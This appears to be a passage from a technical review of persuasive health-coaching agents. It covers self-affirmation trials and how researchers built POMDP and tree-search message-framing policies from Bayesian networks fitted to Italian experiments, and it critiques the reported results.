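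Seaman and colleagues repeated the test in a quit-smoking app with 7,899 users. Half took a kindness quiz at the start, and half, chosen independently, received affirming notifications. Neither increased quitting after a month. This is the largest of the software trials, but only 647 people answered the one-month survey, and 569 of them said they had not smoked in the past week. The success rate of 7.2 per cent of all users therefore mostly reflects who replied, and the trial could have missed a modest effect on smoking.

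Ferrer and Cohen (2019) argue in *Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* that affirmation changes behaviour when people face a psychological threat, have the resources to change, and affirm their values at the right time relative to both. This could explain why Norman and colleagues' students did not benefit. The explanation is less convincing for the quit-smoking app, which Seaman and colleagues chose partly because cravings threaten smokers' sense of competence and the app gives them tools for quitting.

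The most encouraging result comes from an older and much smaller trial. *Leveraging Self-Affirmation to Improve Behavior Change* (Springer, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes how 127 people used an app called Coach for 28 days, with a goal of eating five servings of fruit and vegetables a day. Some wrote a values essay at the start, some answered two kindness questions each week as a "booster", some did both and some did neither. Those who did both met their goal on 72.8 per cent of the days they recorded, compared with 60.4 per cent for those who did neither.

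Springer and colleagues interpret this as an effect of dose. But neither the essay nor the boosters had a detectable benefit alone, and both estimates were slightly negative. The researchers' own check also failed to show that the essay had made people feel affirmed. The combined effect could easily be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.04 in a study they call underpowered.

A conversational agent can also put affirmation into its replies. Mădăras (2025), in *To Deceive or Self-Deceive?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tried this with a diabetes chatbot called CHIP, aiming to make people less inclined to misreport what they eat or how they manage their illness. A language model worded the replies in a neutral, empathic or affirming style. If a user said that work left no time for exercise, the neutral version noted the obstacle, the empathic version asked whether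 it had long been a problem, and the affirming version praised the user for thinking about how to fit exercise in. The affirming version also began the conversation by asking about the user's values.

Twelve people without diabetes played patients, four with each style. Afterwards, average self-esteem on a four-point scale was 2.61 with affirming replies, 2.16 with empathic ones and 1.86 with neutral ones. On a scale of how much people present themselves in a flattering light, the affirming group scored highest (4.38, against 4.14 for neutral and 3.50 for empathic), the opposite of what Mădăras had hoped for. The chatbot stopped responding in eight of the twelve sessions. Mădăras ran no significance test and had not measured self-esteem beforehand, so the differences may just reflect which four people were in each group.

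Even a reliable chatbot might not achieve much with the affirming style alone. As Mădăras notes, the effect is supposed to come from people thinking about their own values. A compliment from software requires less of that thinking.

### Affirmation as an action in a policy

In all these systems, designers decided in advance when to affirm. Coach asked its booster questions on days 5, 12, 19 and 26, and the text-message service sent its affirmations in a fixed order. Mădăras set the chatbot's style in a configuration file before each session. No health coach appears to have used reinforcement learning to learn when to affirm its users. Di Massimo and colleagues' agent couldn't learn this because none of its twenty actions is an affirmation.

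Adding affirmation to the agent's actions would be easy, but learning when to use it is harder, because affirming Anna earns no reward until she reads a warning. Suppose a warning alone would raise her intention by 0.30 standard deviations, and affirming her first would add the meta-analysis's average of 0.14. With a discount factor of 0.9, affirming first is worth 0.9 × 0.44, or about 0.40, so the agent should affirm her before warning her. With a factor of 0.6, affirming first is worth only 0.26, so the agent should send the warning at once. Now suppose affirmation would weaken the warning by 0.14 if Anna had low self-esteem. Even with a factor of 0.9, the agent would then need to be about 62 per cent sure that she didn't have low self-esteem before affirming her.

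The agent's state would need to include Anna's self-esteem, which Di Massimo and colleagues' agent doesn't track, and whether she has recently affirmed a value. Otherwise, it would treat a warning that follows an affirmation like any other warning and could not learn that the order matters.

Timing is another complication. Taber and colleagues cite evidence that affirmation doesn't work once people have already responded defensively. Yet in the 2021 experiment on drinking, people with high self-esteem benefited whether they affirmed before or after reading the message, though always before answering questions about it. Affirmation may therefore work until someone responds defensively, so it is probably too late once Anna has replied that nutritionists change their minds every week. Affirming before the warning is safer. It is still unclear how often to repeat the exercise, because Springer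 and colleagues' trial is too weak to settle the question.

The nearest thing to a trained affirmation policy comes from emotional support. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, built a chatbot that chooses at each turn which of a person's values to encourage. They generated pairs of possible replies in conversations with simulated users and scored each reply by how often the chosen values appeared in what the user said next:

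*R* = *N*₁ + *γN*₂ + *γ*²*N*₃ + …

Here *N*₁ is the number of appearances in the user's next turn, *N*₂ is the number in the turn after that, and so on up to a fixed limit, and *γ* is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reply that led to one appearance in the next turn and two in the turn after that would score 2.8. The researchers then trained the chatbot to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

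This method gives credit for delayed effects, which a health-coaching chatbot would need. But the score counts only talk about values, so the chatbot can score well even if no one accepts an unwelcome fact. A health-coaching chatbot would have to be scored on how people respond to its warnings.

Training an agent on simulated users would also require those users to respond to affirmation as people do. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) had simulated participants re-enact classic psychology experiments. When the participants followed one theory of attitude change, affirming a value protected their self-image whether or not the value was relevant to the task, but when they followed either of two rival theories, the value had to be relevant. An agent trained on such users would learn to affirm values according to whichever theory the programmer had chosen.

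## How is a psychological model turned into a trained dialogue policy?

Di Massimo and colleagues fit a psychological model to data from an experiment, convert it into a simulator of users, and train a program on the simulated users until it has a policy for when to ask a question and when to send a message. Their 2019 paper describes the design but doesn't report a trained agent. The group applied the method to red meat in 2020 and later to exercise.

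### Fitting the psychological model

The 2019 design starts from an experiment with 442 people. They answered eight questions about their attitude to healthy eating, eight about their self-efficacy and three about their intention. Each person then received one of the four types of message, and a second questionnaire measured attitude and intention again. The researchers left the experiment's control group out of the model, so the model can compare the four types with each other but can't show whether any of them is better than no message.

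The researchers summarised the results in a **structural equation model** (SEM), a set of linear equations that link traits to one another and to the answers people give. In simplified form, the two equations that matter most for choosing a message are:

new attitude = *a* × old attitude + *b* × message + *c* × message × self-efficacy + error

change in intention = *d* × new attitude + error

Here "message" is 1 for people who received a particular frame and 0 for everyone else, and each frame has its own *b* and *c*. Attitude is a *mediator*, because the message changes intention by changing attitude. Self-efficacy is a *moderator*, because it changes the message's effect on attitude. Suppose *b* is −0.2 and *c* is 0.1 for the loss frame. The loss message then lowers the attitude of someone with a self-efficacy of 1 by 0.1, and raises the attitude of someone with a self-efficacy of 7 by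 0.5. If *c* were the same for all four frames in these equations, one frame would be best for everybody, and the agent would not need to ask Anna anything.

### From equations to probabilities

To plan a conversation, the agent needs to know how likely each answer and each reaction is, even when Anna has answered only two of the sixteen questions. Di Massimo and colleagues get these probabilities from a **dynamic Bayesian network** (DBN), a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that show which variables depend on which. "Dynamic" means that it covers several points in time, so attitude before the message and attitude after it are separate nodes. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its *parents*. The probability of any complete set of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

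*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = *P*(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × *P*(*X*ₙ | parents of *X*ₙ)

Suppose a loss message gives a confident reader a 60 per cent chance of a high attitude. Suppose also that intention rises in 50 per cent of readers with a high attitude and 10 per cent of the others. The chance that this reader's intention rises is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34 per cent. If a gain message gives the same reader a 40 per cent chance of a high attitude, the chance that intention rises is 26 per cent, so the loss message is the better choice.

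The network uses the SEM's general layout but not its coefficients. The researchers instead estimated the probabilities from the participants' answers, so they needed enough participants for every combination of parent values. They would never have had enough with seven-point answers, so they merged 1 and 2 into "low", 3 to 5 into "medium", and 6 and 7 into "high". This cuts the number of possible answer sets for the eight attitude questions from 5,764,801 to 6,561, but it discards information. For example, the network treats 3 and 5 as the same answer from Anna, but 5 and 6 as different answers.

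Even after merging, there were far more possible combinations of values than participants. Attitude after the message depends on the eight attitude answers, the message and self-efficacy, which by the paper's count gives 3⁸ × 2⁴ × 3 = 314,928 combinations, or more than 700 for each participant. That count assumes a person could receive several of the four message types at once. Each person receives only one, which reduces the number to 78,732, but that is still 178 for each participant.

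The researchers' solution was an approximation called the *noisy-OR*. It assumes that each parent has its own chance of producing the effect, whatever the other parents do. The effect is then absent only if every parent fails to produce it:

*P*(effect) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

If a favourable answer to one question has a 30 per cent chance of producing a high attitude, and the message has a 20 per cent chance, then together they have a chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 per cent. The researchers therefore need one probability for each parent instead of one for each combination of parents. With some changes to the network, this reduces the 314,928 cases to 3 × 2 × 3 = 18, which leaves about 25 participants per case.

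In its plain form, this shortcut conflicts with the purpose of the model. If all the causes act independently, self-efficacy can't alter the effect of a message, an interaction that *c* represented in the SEM. The three factors in 3 × 2 × 3 may be one question, one message and self-efficacy, which would allow that interaction. But the paper doesn't show the changed network, so readers can't check this.

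In later studies, the group used a program to look for the arrows. *Connecting Social Psychology and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catellani, Carfora and Piastra, 2021) used data from 272 Italians who read messages about exercising at home during the first Covid-19 lockdown. The researchers chose which traits to measure based on theory. For each variable, the program then looked for the parents that most reduced uncertainty about it, excluding arrows that ran backwards in time, and kept the network that predicted best. The 2023 exercise study, *A theory-based and data-driven approach*, combined the two methods by first testing an SEM and then using the program to add whichever extra variables, such as age or perceived control, improved the predictions.

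The later studies also split participants into thirds on most scales, so "high" meant high compared with the other participants. Catellani, Carfora and Piastra (2022), in *Framing and Tailoring Prefactual Messages to Reduce Red Meat Consumption*, asked 545 Italians how severe they considered various diseases. The ratings averaged 4.16 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of only 0.63. If the ratings followed a bell curve, "low" meant below about 3.9 and "high" meant above about 4.4. Anna could move from "low" to "high" by raising four of her six answers by one point each.

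### What is a message worth to Anna?

The network can provide an expected effect for each frame. The 2022 meat study sorts changes in intention into five groups of about equal size and scores them from 2 for "high-positive" to −2 for "high-negative". Suppose Anna's chances of falling into these groups after a gain message are 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10 per cent, from highest score to lowest. The message's expected effect is then 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.4.

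These chances depend on Anna's traits, and the app will know only some of them. Catellani and colleagues give a formula for this situation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*E*(*m* | *t*) = Σ *w*(*z*) × *p*(*z* | *m*, *t*, *u*) × *p*(*u*)

Here *m* is the message, *t* the traits Anna has reported, *u* a possible set of values for the traits she hasn't reported, *z* a change in intention and *w*(*z*) its score. The sum runs over every *z* and every *u*. The app works out the expected score for each kind of person Anna could be, given her reported traits, and then takes a weighted average. Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, they can attribute a difference between frames to the frames themselves rather than to who read them.

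Anyone who wants to build on this formula should correct its weights first. The term *p*(*u*) is how common a set of traits is among all participants, regardless of what Anna has reported. But people who worry about losses may also tend to consider diseases severe, so her answer about one should change the probabilities for the other, and the correct weight is *p*(*u* | *t*). The error did not affect the study, because the researchers assumed that they knew all the traits, but it would matter in an app that stops after three questions.

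The signs of the scores are more worrying. The researchers subtracted the earlier intention from the later one, and they measured intention to *eat* red and processed meat. A "high-positive" change therefore means wanting to eat more meat, yet it scores 2. Unless the researchers reversed the scale in a step they didn't describe, the formula ranks the messages backwards, and an agent trained on the printed version would learn to send Anna the messages that most increased her intention to eat meat.

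### Questions and messages as moves

The next step is to treat the conversation as a POMDP, the model of choice under uncertainty in which the agent never sees the true state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought this approach to artificial intelligence from operations research. In the healthy-eating agent, the hidden state consists of the user's self-efficacy and her attitude after the message. The actions are the sixteen questions and four messages. The DBN provides the three functions that a POMDP needs:

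- The *transition function*, *T*, gives the probability of each next state after an action. A message may change Anna's attitude, whereas a question should leave it as it was.
- The *observation function*, *O*, gives the probability of each answer in each state. It covers the chance that Anna gives a confident answer although her self-efficacy is low.
- The *reward function*, *R*, gives the expected change in intention.

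After each action *a* and answer *o*, the agent updates its belief state *b*, which holds a probability for every possible state *s*. The new probability of a state *s*′ is:

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o* | *a*, *s*′) × Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*) ÷ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*)

The sum over the old states *s* gives the probability of *s*′ before the agent knows the answer. The observation function then raises that probability if the answer is typical of *s*′ and lowers it if not. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

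The value of a belief state is the total reward the agent can expect if it always picks the best action from there on:

*V*(*b*) = the highest value, over all actions *a*, of *R*(*b*, *a*) + *γ* × Σ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) × *V*(*b*′)

The first part is the immediate reward, and the second is the discounted value of the belief states that the possible answers would lead to. A question has no immediate reward, so all its value comes from the second part. The formula defines *V* in terms of itself, and the agent solves it by working backwards from the end of the conversation.

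### To ask or to send?

Suppose, as an invented example, that Anna is equally likely to have a high or low prevention focus. A loss message earns a reward of 0.8 if her focus is high and −0.4 if it is low. A gain message earns 0.1 if her focus is high and 0.5 if it is low. The app may ask up to two questions, each of which identifies her focus correctly 80 per cent of the time. Each question takes one turn, which multiplies any later reward by 0.9.

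If the app sends a message without asking first, the loss message has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The gain message is better, with an expected value of 0.30.

If the app asks first, Anna is equally likely to answer "high" or "low". After "high", the update rule raises the probability of a high prevention focus to 80 per cent, and the loss message is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56. After "low", the probability falls to 20 per cent, and the gain message is worth 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.42. The average is 0.49. Asking uses up a turn, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.49, or about 0.44. That is more than 0.30, so the app should ask.

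Now suppose Anna answers "high". The app could send the loss message, which is worth 0.56, or ask its second question. There is a 68 per cent chance that she answers "high" again, which would raise the probability to 94 per cent and the value of the loss message to 0.73. Otherwise the two answers cancel out, the odds are even again, and the best message is worth 0.30. Asking is therefore worth 0.59 on average, which the discount reduces to 0.53. This is less than 0.56, so the app should send the loss message now.

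| What the app knows | Probability of high prevention focus | Loss message | Gain message | Ask a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.44** |
| Anna answered "high" | 80% | **0.56** | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Anna answered "low" | 20% | −0.16 | **0.42** | 0.38 |

This result depends on the two-question limit. Without it, the app could ask a third question after two conflicting answers instead of settling for 0.30. Asking again after the first "high" would then be worth about 0.58, so the app should do that instead of sending the message. Limiting the questions to spare Anna's patience therefore changes what the app does even before it reaches the limit.

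The example also shows why the 2019 paper describes the best value as "piecewise linear and convex". If *p* is the probability of a high prevention focus, the loss message is worth 1.2*p* − 0.4 and the gain message 0.5 − 0.4*p*. These plot as two straight lines that cross where *p* is about 56 per cent. The best message is the one whose line is higher, so the graph of the best value is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the crossing. Longer plans, such as "ask, then send whichever message fits the answer", add more lines, and the highest line at each *p* still gives the best value.

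A question is useful only if its answer could change which action is best. An app that is already 80 per cent sure gains nothing from a question that could only move it to 70 or 90 per cent, if the best action is the same at both. An educational test is different because the examiner wants an accurate estimate for its own sake. *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes a related method for tests, in which a neural network learns from simulated examinees which question to ask next, and presents it as a remedy for methods that pick each question without looking ahead.

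Questions are also useless if one frame works best for everybody, which may well be the case with red meat. *A Cognitive-Emotional Model to Explain Message Framing Effects* (Carfora, Pastore and Catellani, 2021) reports that the group's 2019 and 2020 studies found non-loss messages persuaded most people, whatever they had believed before.

With these numbers, asking a single question is worth the delay only if the answer is accurate at least 60 per cent of the time. A second question may reveal less than the calculation assumes, because the update rule treats Anna's answers as independent once her prevention focus is fixed. If she plays down her worries in her first answer, she will probably do the same in her second. The app would still count the two answers as separate pieces of evidence, making its estimate too confident.

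### Searching the possible conversations

A person can solve the two-question example by hand, but not the healthy-eating agent's problem. Each of the agent's sixteen questions is either unanswered or has one of three answers, which allows 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, records of what the user has said. The policy needs an action for every record that could occur.

Di Massimo and colleagues therefore chose **Monte Carlo tree search**, which estimates the value of actions by trying them out in simulated conversations. The search builds a tree whose branches are possible actions and answers, and it repeats four steps:

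1. Starting from the current situation, follow the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Add a new action or answer there.
3. Simulate the rest of the conversation and note the reward.
4. Use that reward to update the average for every action along the path.

"Most promising" can't simply mean "highest average so far", or a good action that got an unlucky result early on might never get another chance. The version that Di Massimo and colleagues adopted adds a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried:

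score = average reward + *k* × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

*N* is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, *n* is the number that chose this action, and *k* sets how strongly the search favours less-tried actions. Suppose that of 100 simulated conversations with Anna, 66 began with a question and averaged 0.44, 30 began with a gain message and averaged 0.30, and four began with a loss message and averaged 0.20. With *k* at 0.4, the scores are 0.55, 0.46 and 0.63. The next simulation will therefore try the loss message. Its average is the lowest, but four attempts are too few to make that average reliable. As the attempts add up, the bonus shrinks and the search concentrates on the question.

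The search also has to account for the hidden state. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced a method that uses random samples both to update the belief state and to search from it. If the app estimates an 80 per cent chance that Anna has a high prevention focus, about 80 of every 100 simulations will assume that she does. The search needs only a program that takes an action and returns an answer and a reward, not a full table of probabilities, and the DBN can serve as that program.

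Tree search has to undo one message before it tries another, which is impossible with a real user. Piastra, one of the designers of the healthy-eating agent, points out in the lecture slides *AlphaZero, MuZero* that most simulators don't allow this either, and that the program needs a model of its environment to do it. The slides also list three weaknesses of plain tree search: it produces a policy only for the situations it has searched, it can give different results from the same starting point, and it doesn't carry over what it learned from one conversation to the next. Keeping the whole tree would solve the last problem, but the tree would soon become enormous.

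The group's later work therefore added a neural network, following the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games such as Go. Given a situation, the network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the final reward. The probabilities direct the search towards actions that worked in similar situations, and the estimate removes the need to simulate the rest of the conversation. To train the network, the program holds a conversation with a simulated user, searching before each move, and records the final reward and how often the search tried each action. It then adjusts the network to bring its outputs closer to those records, and repeats the process. The improved network makes the next search better, which produces better records for further training. After many rounds, the network can suggest an action in any situation, including ones that no search has visited.

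In the 2023 exercise study, the DBN generated the simulated users' answers one at a time, each consistent with the answers before it. Each answer reveals a trait with certainty, so the agent is uncertain only about the traits it hasn't asked about. This assumes more reliable answers than the example above, where one in five was wrong. The experiment measured perceived control, for example, with five items, so a chatbot that asked only one of them would measure it less reliably.

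The researchers then converted the trained network into a decision tree. At each point they kept only the most probable action and added a branch for each possible answer. The resulting chatbot asks three to six questions, chooses a frame and sends messages in that frame. If every question has three possible answers, the tree sorts users into between 27 and 729 groups. A designer can read the tree to see why Anna got a loss message, which would be difficult with the neural network alone. The chatbot also doesn't need to search while she waits.

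### What if the simulated users are wrong?

Training finds a good policy for the simulated users. Whether it is good for Anna depends on how closely they resemble her, and more training can't correct a mistake in the simulator. Suppose that, in the example above, a loss message is really worth 0.3 to people with a high prevention focus instead of 0.8. The trained app will still ask its question and send the loss message after a "high" answer. The expected value of doing so was 0.56 in the simulator, but it is really 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.16. Including the users who answer "low", the policy is worth 0.26, less than the 0.30 from skipping the question and sending everyone the gain message. The policy does better than sending everyone the gain message only if the loss message is really worth more than about 0.41 to people with a high prevention focus, roughly half of what the simulator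 assumed.

Errors of this size are plausible with so few participants. In the 2021 exercise study, each variable measured after the messages has six parents in the network. Six variables with three levels each have 729 combinations, but only 272 people took part. The network scored 0.99 for the people whose answers it was built on and 0.58 for people left out, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

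The method also assumes that effects are stable. Di Massimo and colleagues' network treats self-efficacy as constant, although Anna's may drop after a failed attempt at lentil soup. In the 2022 meat study, participants read eight messages in one sitting and reported their intention only immediately afterwards. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend sending messages over two weeks or more, as the 2023 study did. The timing of the questions could matter too. Participants in the meat study answered the questionnaire a week before they read the messages, whereas a chatbot may send a message right after asking Anna how likely she thinks she is to get cancer. The question alone might worry her, but the simulator cannot represent that.

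Finally, the method assumes that one type of message suits the whole intervention. Each participant in these experiments received messages in a single frame, so the agent can't learn from the data how people respond to a mixture, such as whether to warn Anna on Monday and encourage her on Tuesday. It learns only how to order its questions and which one frame to choose afterwards.

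## How well do these models predict which message will work?

The group behind the healthy-eating agent has fitted networks of this kind to data from four experiments with Italian adults, on home exercise (2021), red meat (2022), exercise in general (2023) and exercise after the age of 50 (2025). The networks are somewhat better than guessing at predicting whose intentions will change. But choosing a message for Anna requires predicting how much each of the four frames would change her intention, and these studies don't show that the networks can do that.

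### Home exercise in lockdown

Catellani and colleagues ran the 2021 study as an online survey in April 2020. The 272 participants answered questions about themselves, read an infographic with six short messages in one of the four frames, and answered more questions. Between 67 and 70 people saw each frame, and the study had no message-free control group.

The average intention to exercise at home was 5.15 on a seven-point scale before the messages and 5.17 afterwards. The published figures imply that individual answers changed more, with a standard deviation of about one point, so some people's intentions rose and others' fell. The messages may have encouraged some readers and put off others, but answers also vary a little by chance when people are asked the same question twice. Without a group that read no messages, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the change came from the messages.

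Carfora and Catellani (2021), in *The Effect of Persuasive Messages in Promoting Home-Based Physical Activity During COVID-19*, analysed the same participants and judged the non-loss frame the most persuasive. They inferred this from the links between reactions and intentions within each group, not from a larger rise in intention. They also concluded that loss messages were counterproductive for people who already had a favourable attitude to exercising at home. In their model, that earlier attitude had a direct effect of −0.27 on intention after loss messages, but also an indirect effect of +0.20 through attitude after the messages, so the net effect was close to zero.

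Catellani and colleagues used the *area under the curve* (AUC) to measure how well their network predicts. Suppose a model gave Anna and her neighbour each a probability that their intention would rise, and then Anna's rose and her neighbour's fell. The AUC is the share of such pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the person whose intention rose. The researchers sorted people into five groups, from the largest falls to the largest rises, and averaged the AUC over all pairs of groups.

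The network's score of 0.58 for left-out participants therefore means it would put 58 of every 100 pairs in the right order, compared with 50 for guessing. Even this score is probably slightly too high. The researchers tried many networks and kept the one with the best combined score, which included the score for left-out participants, and the best of many scores is usually partly due to luck.

### Which frame for which meat-eater?

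Catellani and colleagues selected 545 Italians for the 2022 study, all of whom ate at least three portions of red or processed meat a week. Each participant read eight messages in one frame, then immediately reported how often they intended to eat such meat over the next month.

To find out which frame suits whom, the researchers created 6,561 simulated people, one for every combination of eight traits at a low, medium or high level. They used their network to calculate the expected effect of each frame on each simulated person. Then they picked out the most extreme 2 per cent of each kind, such as those with the strongest response to loss messages, and described what these had in common:

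| Intention to eat meat | Prevention focus | How severe they consider diseases | Best frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Loss |
| High | High | Low | All frames work equally well |
| Medium | Medium | High | Gain |
| Medium | Low | High | Non-gain |
| Medium | Low | Low | Non-loss |
| Low | High | High | Non-loss |
| Low | Low | Low | None: every frame pushes them the wrong way |

If it is right, the last row is the most useful one for a designer. The researchers suggest that these people already eat little meat, don't worry much about disease, and resent messages about a goal they have already reached. An agent should send them no messages, an option the healthy-eating agent did not have.

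The table describes simulated people whom the researchers chose because the predictions for them were extreme. It covers only seven of the 27 possible combinations of its three traits. If Anna is in the middle on all three, no row applies to her. The table also agrees only partly with regulatory focus theory. According to the theory, loss and non-loss messages should suit people with a high prevention focus. Two rows match this, but a non-loss message is also the best predicted choice for one group with a low prevention focus.

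Each row is based on few real people. Each frame went to between 134 and 141 participants, so if the three traits were unrelated, about five people per frame would have any particular combination. In groups that small, the best frame may be ahead only by chance. Even if the frames made no difference, the best of four groups of five people would come out about 0.65 above the true average on the researchers' scale, which runs from −2 to 2. The network also includes how carefully people read the messages and whether they think one person's diet matters, which divides the participants further.

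### Did anyone want less meat?

On the published averages, the messages failed. The intention to eat meat rose from 4.16 to 4.38, and it rose with every frame:

| Frame | Average before | Average after | Change | Standard deviation before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 4.28 | 4.35 | +0.07 | 1.11 |
| Non-loss | 4.15 | 4.41 | +0.26 | 3.02 |
| Non-gain | 4.15 | 4.35 | +0.20 | 3.18 |
| Loss | 4.05 | 4.39 | +0.34 | 4.23 |

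However, three of the standard deviations are impossible. On a scale from 1 to 7, the standard deviation can't go above about 3, even if half the people answer 1 and half answer 7. A few wrong values in the data are a more likely cause than misprints, because the four standard deviations combine to give the 3.10 that the researchers report for the whole sample.

Someone may have stored a missing answer as −99. Averaged with two ordinary answers, it would give that person an intention score of about −30. In a group of 134, one such score would raise the standard deviation to about 3.1 and lower the average by about 0.26, roughly the size of the rises in the table. This is a guess, and errors in the other direction would mean the true rises were larger. The gain group has a plausible standard deviation, and its intention hardly changed. A few wrong values would matter much less for the profiles,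 because the network uses only which fifth of the sample each change falls into.

The direction of the scores matters more for the profiles. If the researchers counted a stronger intention to eat meat as a success, as their formula implies, the table of profiles lists the worst frame for each group, not the best, and every message persuades the people in its last row.

Some indirect evidence suggests that they reversed the scale without mentioning it. People who give an unusually low answer the first time tend to give a more typical one the second time, whatever happens in between (*regression to the mean*). People with a low intention to eat meat should therefore tend to report a higher one later. The group that reacts worst to all four frames has a low intention, as one would expect if a rise counted as a failure. But then the last row may not show messages backfiring, because those people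 may have reported a higher intention the second time just because their first answers were unusually low.

### Two weeks of daily messages

Researchers recruited 564 people online, with an average age of 30, for the 2023 study *A theory-based and data-driven approach*. Each participant received one message a day for two weeks through a phone app. The frames may have overlapped, because the article's example of a non-gain message ("you will avoid the risk of cardiovascular problems") is really a non-loss message. If participants received it in that form, the network had to distinguish between two frames that were partly the same.

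The network's AUC was 0.66 for participants left out of its training. The researchers also tested it on 41 patients with heart problems, whose average age was 60, and got 0.58. They consider this drop acceptable because the two groups differed so much, especially in age. But 41 people are too few to distinguish 0.58 from guessing. The wider project aimed to build a coaching system for older people with chronic conditions, so the patients are probably more like its future users than the young online sample is.

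The AUC of 0.66 measures how well the network predicts people's intentions, not how often it picks the right message, and much of that predictive ability may have nothing to do with the frame. For example, someone who already scores 7 can't go any higher, so a model given only people's starting intentions would probably beat 0.5. The researchers could measure the frame's contribution by removing it from the network and checking how far the AUC falls, but the article doesn't report this.

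The AUC of 0.66 also comes from tests that used measures from the full questionnaire. The chatbot profiles each user in only three to six exchanges, so it has less information and probably predicts less accurately.

In the same study, people who felt more hopeful after reading the messages found them more involving (a coefficient of 0.87), while people who felt calmer (−0.33) or angrier (−0.55) found them less involving. People who found the messages more involving tended to think about them more deeply, and those who thought more deeply tended to have a stronger intention to exercise.

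Promotion-focused people felt more hopeful and calmer. Hope raised their involvement by 0.44, and calm lowered it by 0.11. Prevention-focused people felt less hopeful and less calm. Having less hope lowered their involvement by 0.12, and being less calm raised it by 0.07. The researchers recommend giving prevention-focused people more hope and making promotion-focused people less calm. The second recommendation raises an ethical question.

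The evidence for these links is weaker than the coefficients suggest. The researchers randomly assigned frames, not emotions, and they asked about emotions, involvement and intention in the same questionnaire at the end. People may have felt hopeful because they were enjoying the messages. The results also don't show which frame to send. *Affective components in promoting physical activity* (Carfora, Biella and Catellani, 2022), a related trial, found that gain messages made people both more hopeful and calmer than loss messages did. If the coefficients are right, a gain message would increase Anna's involvement by making her more hopeful and reduce it by making her calmer.

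### What happens without messages?

Carfora and colleagues ran their trial in the same month as the 2023 study and used the same app, but they included a control group that received no messages. The 237 people in the final sample all exercised less than health guidelines recommend, and each group had 46 to 49 members.

The message frames had no direct effect on intention or on how much exercise people reported. But gain and non-gain messages made people expect exercise to be more pleasant, and people who expected this reported more exercise and stronger intentions. In *Affective components in promoting physical activity*, average intention rose from 4.14 to 4.56 among people who received no messages, a rise of 0.42, compared with 0.52 for non-loss messages, 0.10 for loss messages and 0.05 for non-gain messages. With groups this small, the differences could be due to chance. But because intention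 also rose without messages, a rise after two weeks of messages is not evidence that the messages caused it.

The best frame had also changed since the lockdown, when the group favoured non-loss messages. Carfora and colleagues suggest that people stuck at home mainly wanted to avoid getting out of shape. If this plausible explanation is right, a policy trained on the data from April 2020 was already out of date two years later.

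### Older adults

Catellani and Piastra (2025), in *Promoting physical activity in middle-aged and older adults through digital intervention*, also sent messages through an app for two weeks, to 305 adults aged 50 to 80. They used only gain and non-loss frames, and combined each with either physical or mental benefits. Only people who began with low activity and a low intention to exercise became more willing to exercise, and only under certain combinations of frame, prevention focus and how likely they thought they were to become ill.

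If this is right, an agent should first ask people how much they exercise and how much they intend to. Perhaps none of these messages is worth sending to a 70-year-old who already swims every morning.

However, low scores also tend to rise because of regression to the mean. Everyone in Carfora and colleagues' control group exercised too little, and their intentions rose without any messages. Regression to the mean doesn't explain why only some combinations worked, but chance might. Splitting 305 people among four kinds of message gives groups of about 76. If a third of each group started with low activity and intention, dividing them by three levels of prevention focus and three of perceived risk would leave an average of fewer than three people in each combination.

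### Does the policy's choice beat a random one?

None of the four studies appears to have compared people who received the policy's chosen message with people who received a random or fixed one. In each, the researchers ran the experiment first and derived the policy, or the network for training it, from the results, so no participant received a message chosen by a policy.

Comparing a policy with a fixed message matters as much as comparing it with a random one. A policy that asks Anna six questions takes up her time, so it should do better than one that asks nothing and sends everybody the frame that works best on average. The fixed message may be hard to beat. *Promoting active aging through communication* (Picciafoco, Vezzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar experiment with 312 people over 50, which measured activity instead of intention. Overall, non-loss messages about mental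 health increased light and moderate activity and reduced the time people spent sitting. The best message also varied with people's interests. For example, those with little interest in mental health did more light activity after gain messages about it. But the experiment doesn't show whether tailoring messages to these interests would have worked better than sending everyone the non-loss messages about mental health.

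The researchers could roughly test the policy's effect on intention without recruiting more participants. About a quarter of the 564 participants in the 2023 study must have received, by chance, the frame that the policy would have chosen for them. If the policy works, the intentions of these 141 or so people should have risen more than those of the other 423. To keep the test fair, the researchers would have to work out each person's best frame from a network fitted without that person's data. A comparison of this size would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. In Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average benefit of matching frames to existing traits was a correlation of 0.15, equivalent to about 0.30 standard deviations, so the existing data could probably reveal a benefit of that size.

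## How does a virtual coach learn from repeated conversations?

The Italian group sent each participant one kind of message and derived a policy afterwards. Researchers at Delft University of Technology instead had a virtual coach talk with the same people up to five times. They computed policies from the early conversations and used those policies to choose the messages in the later ones. This let them see how people changed from one message to the next, and compare a learned policy with one that sends everybody the same message.

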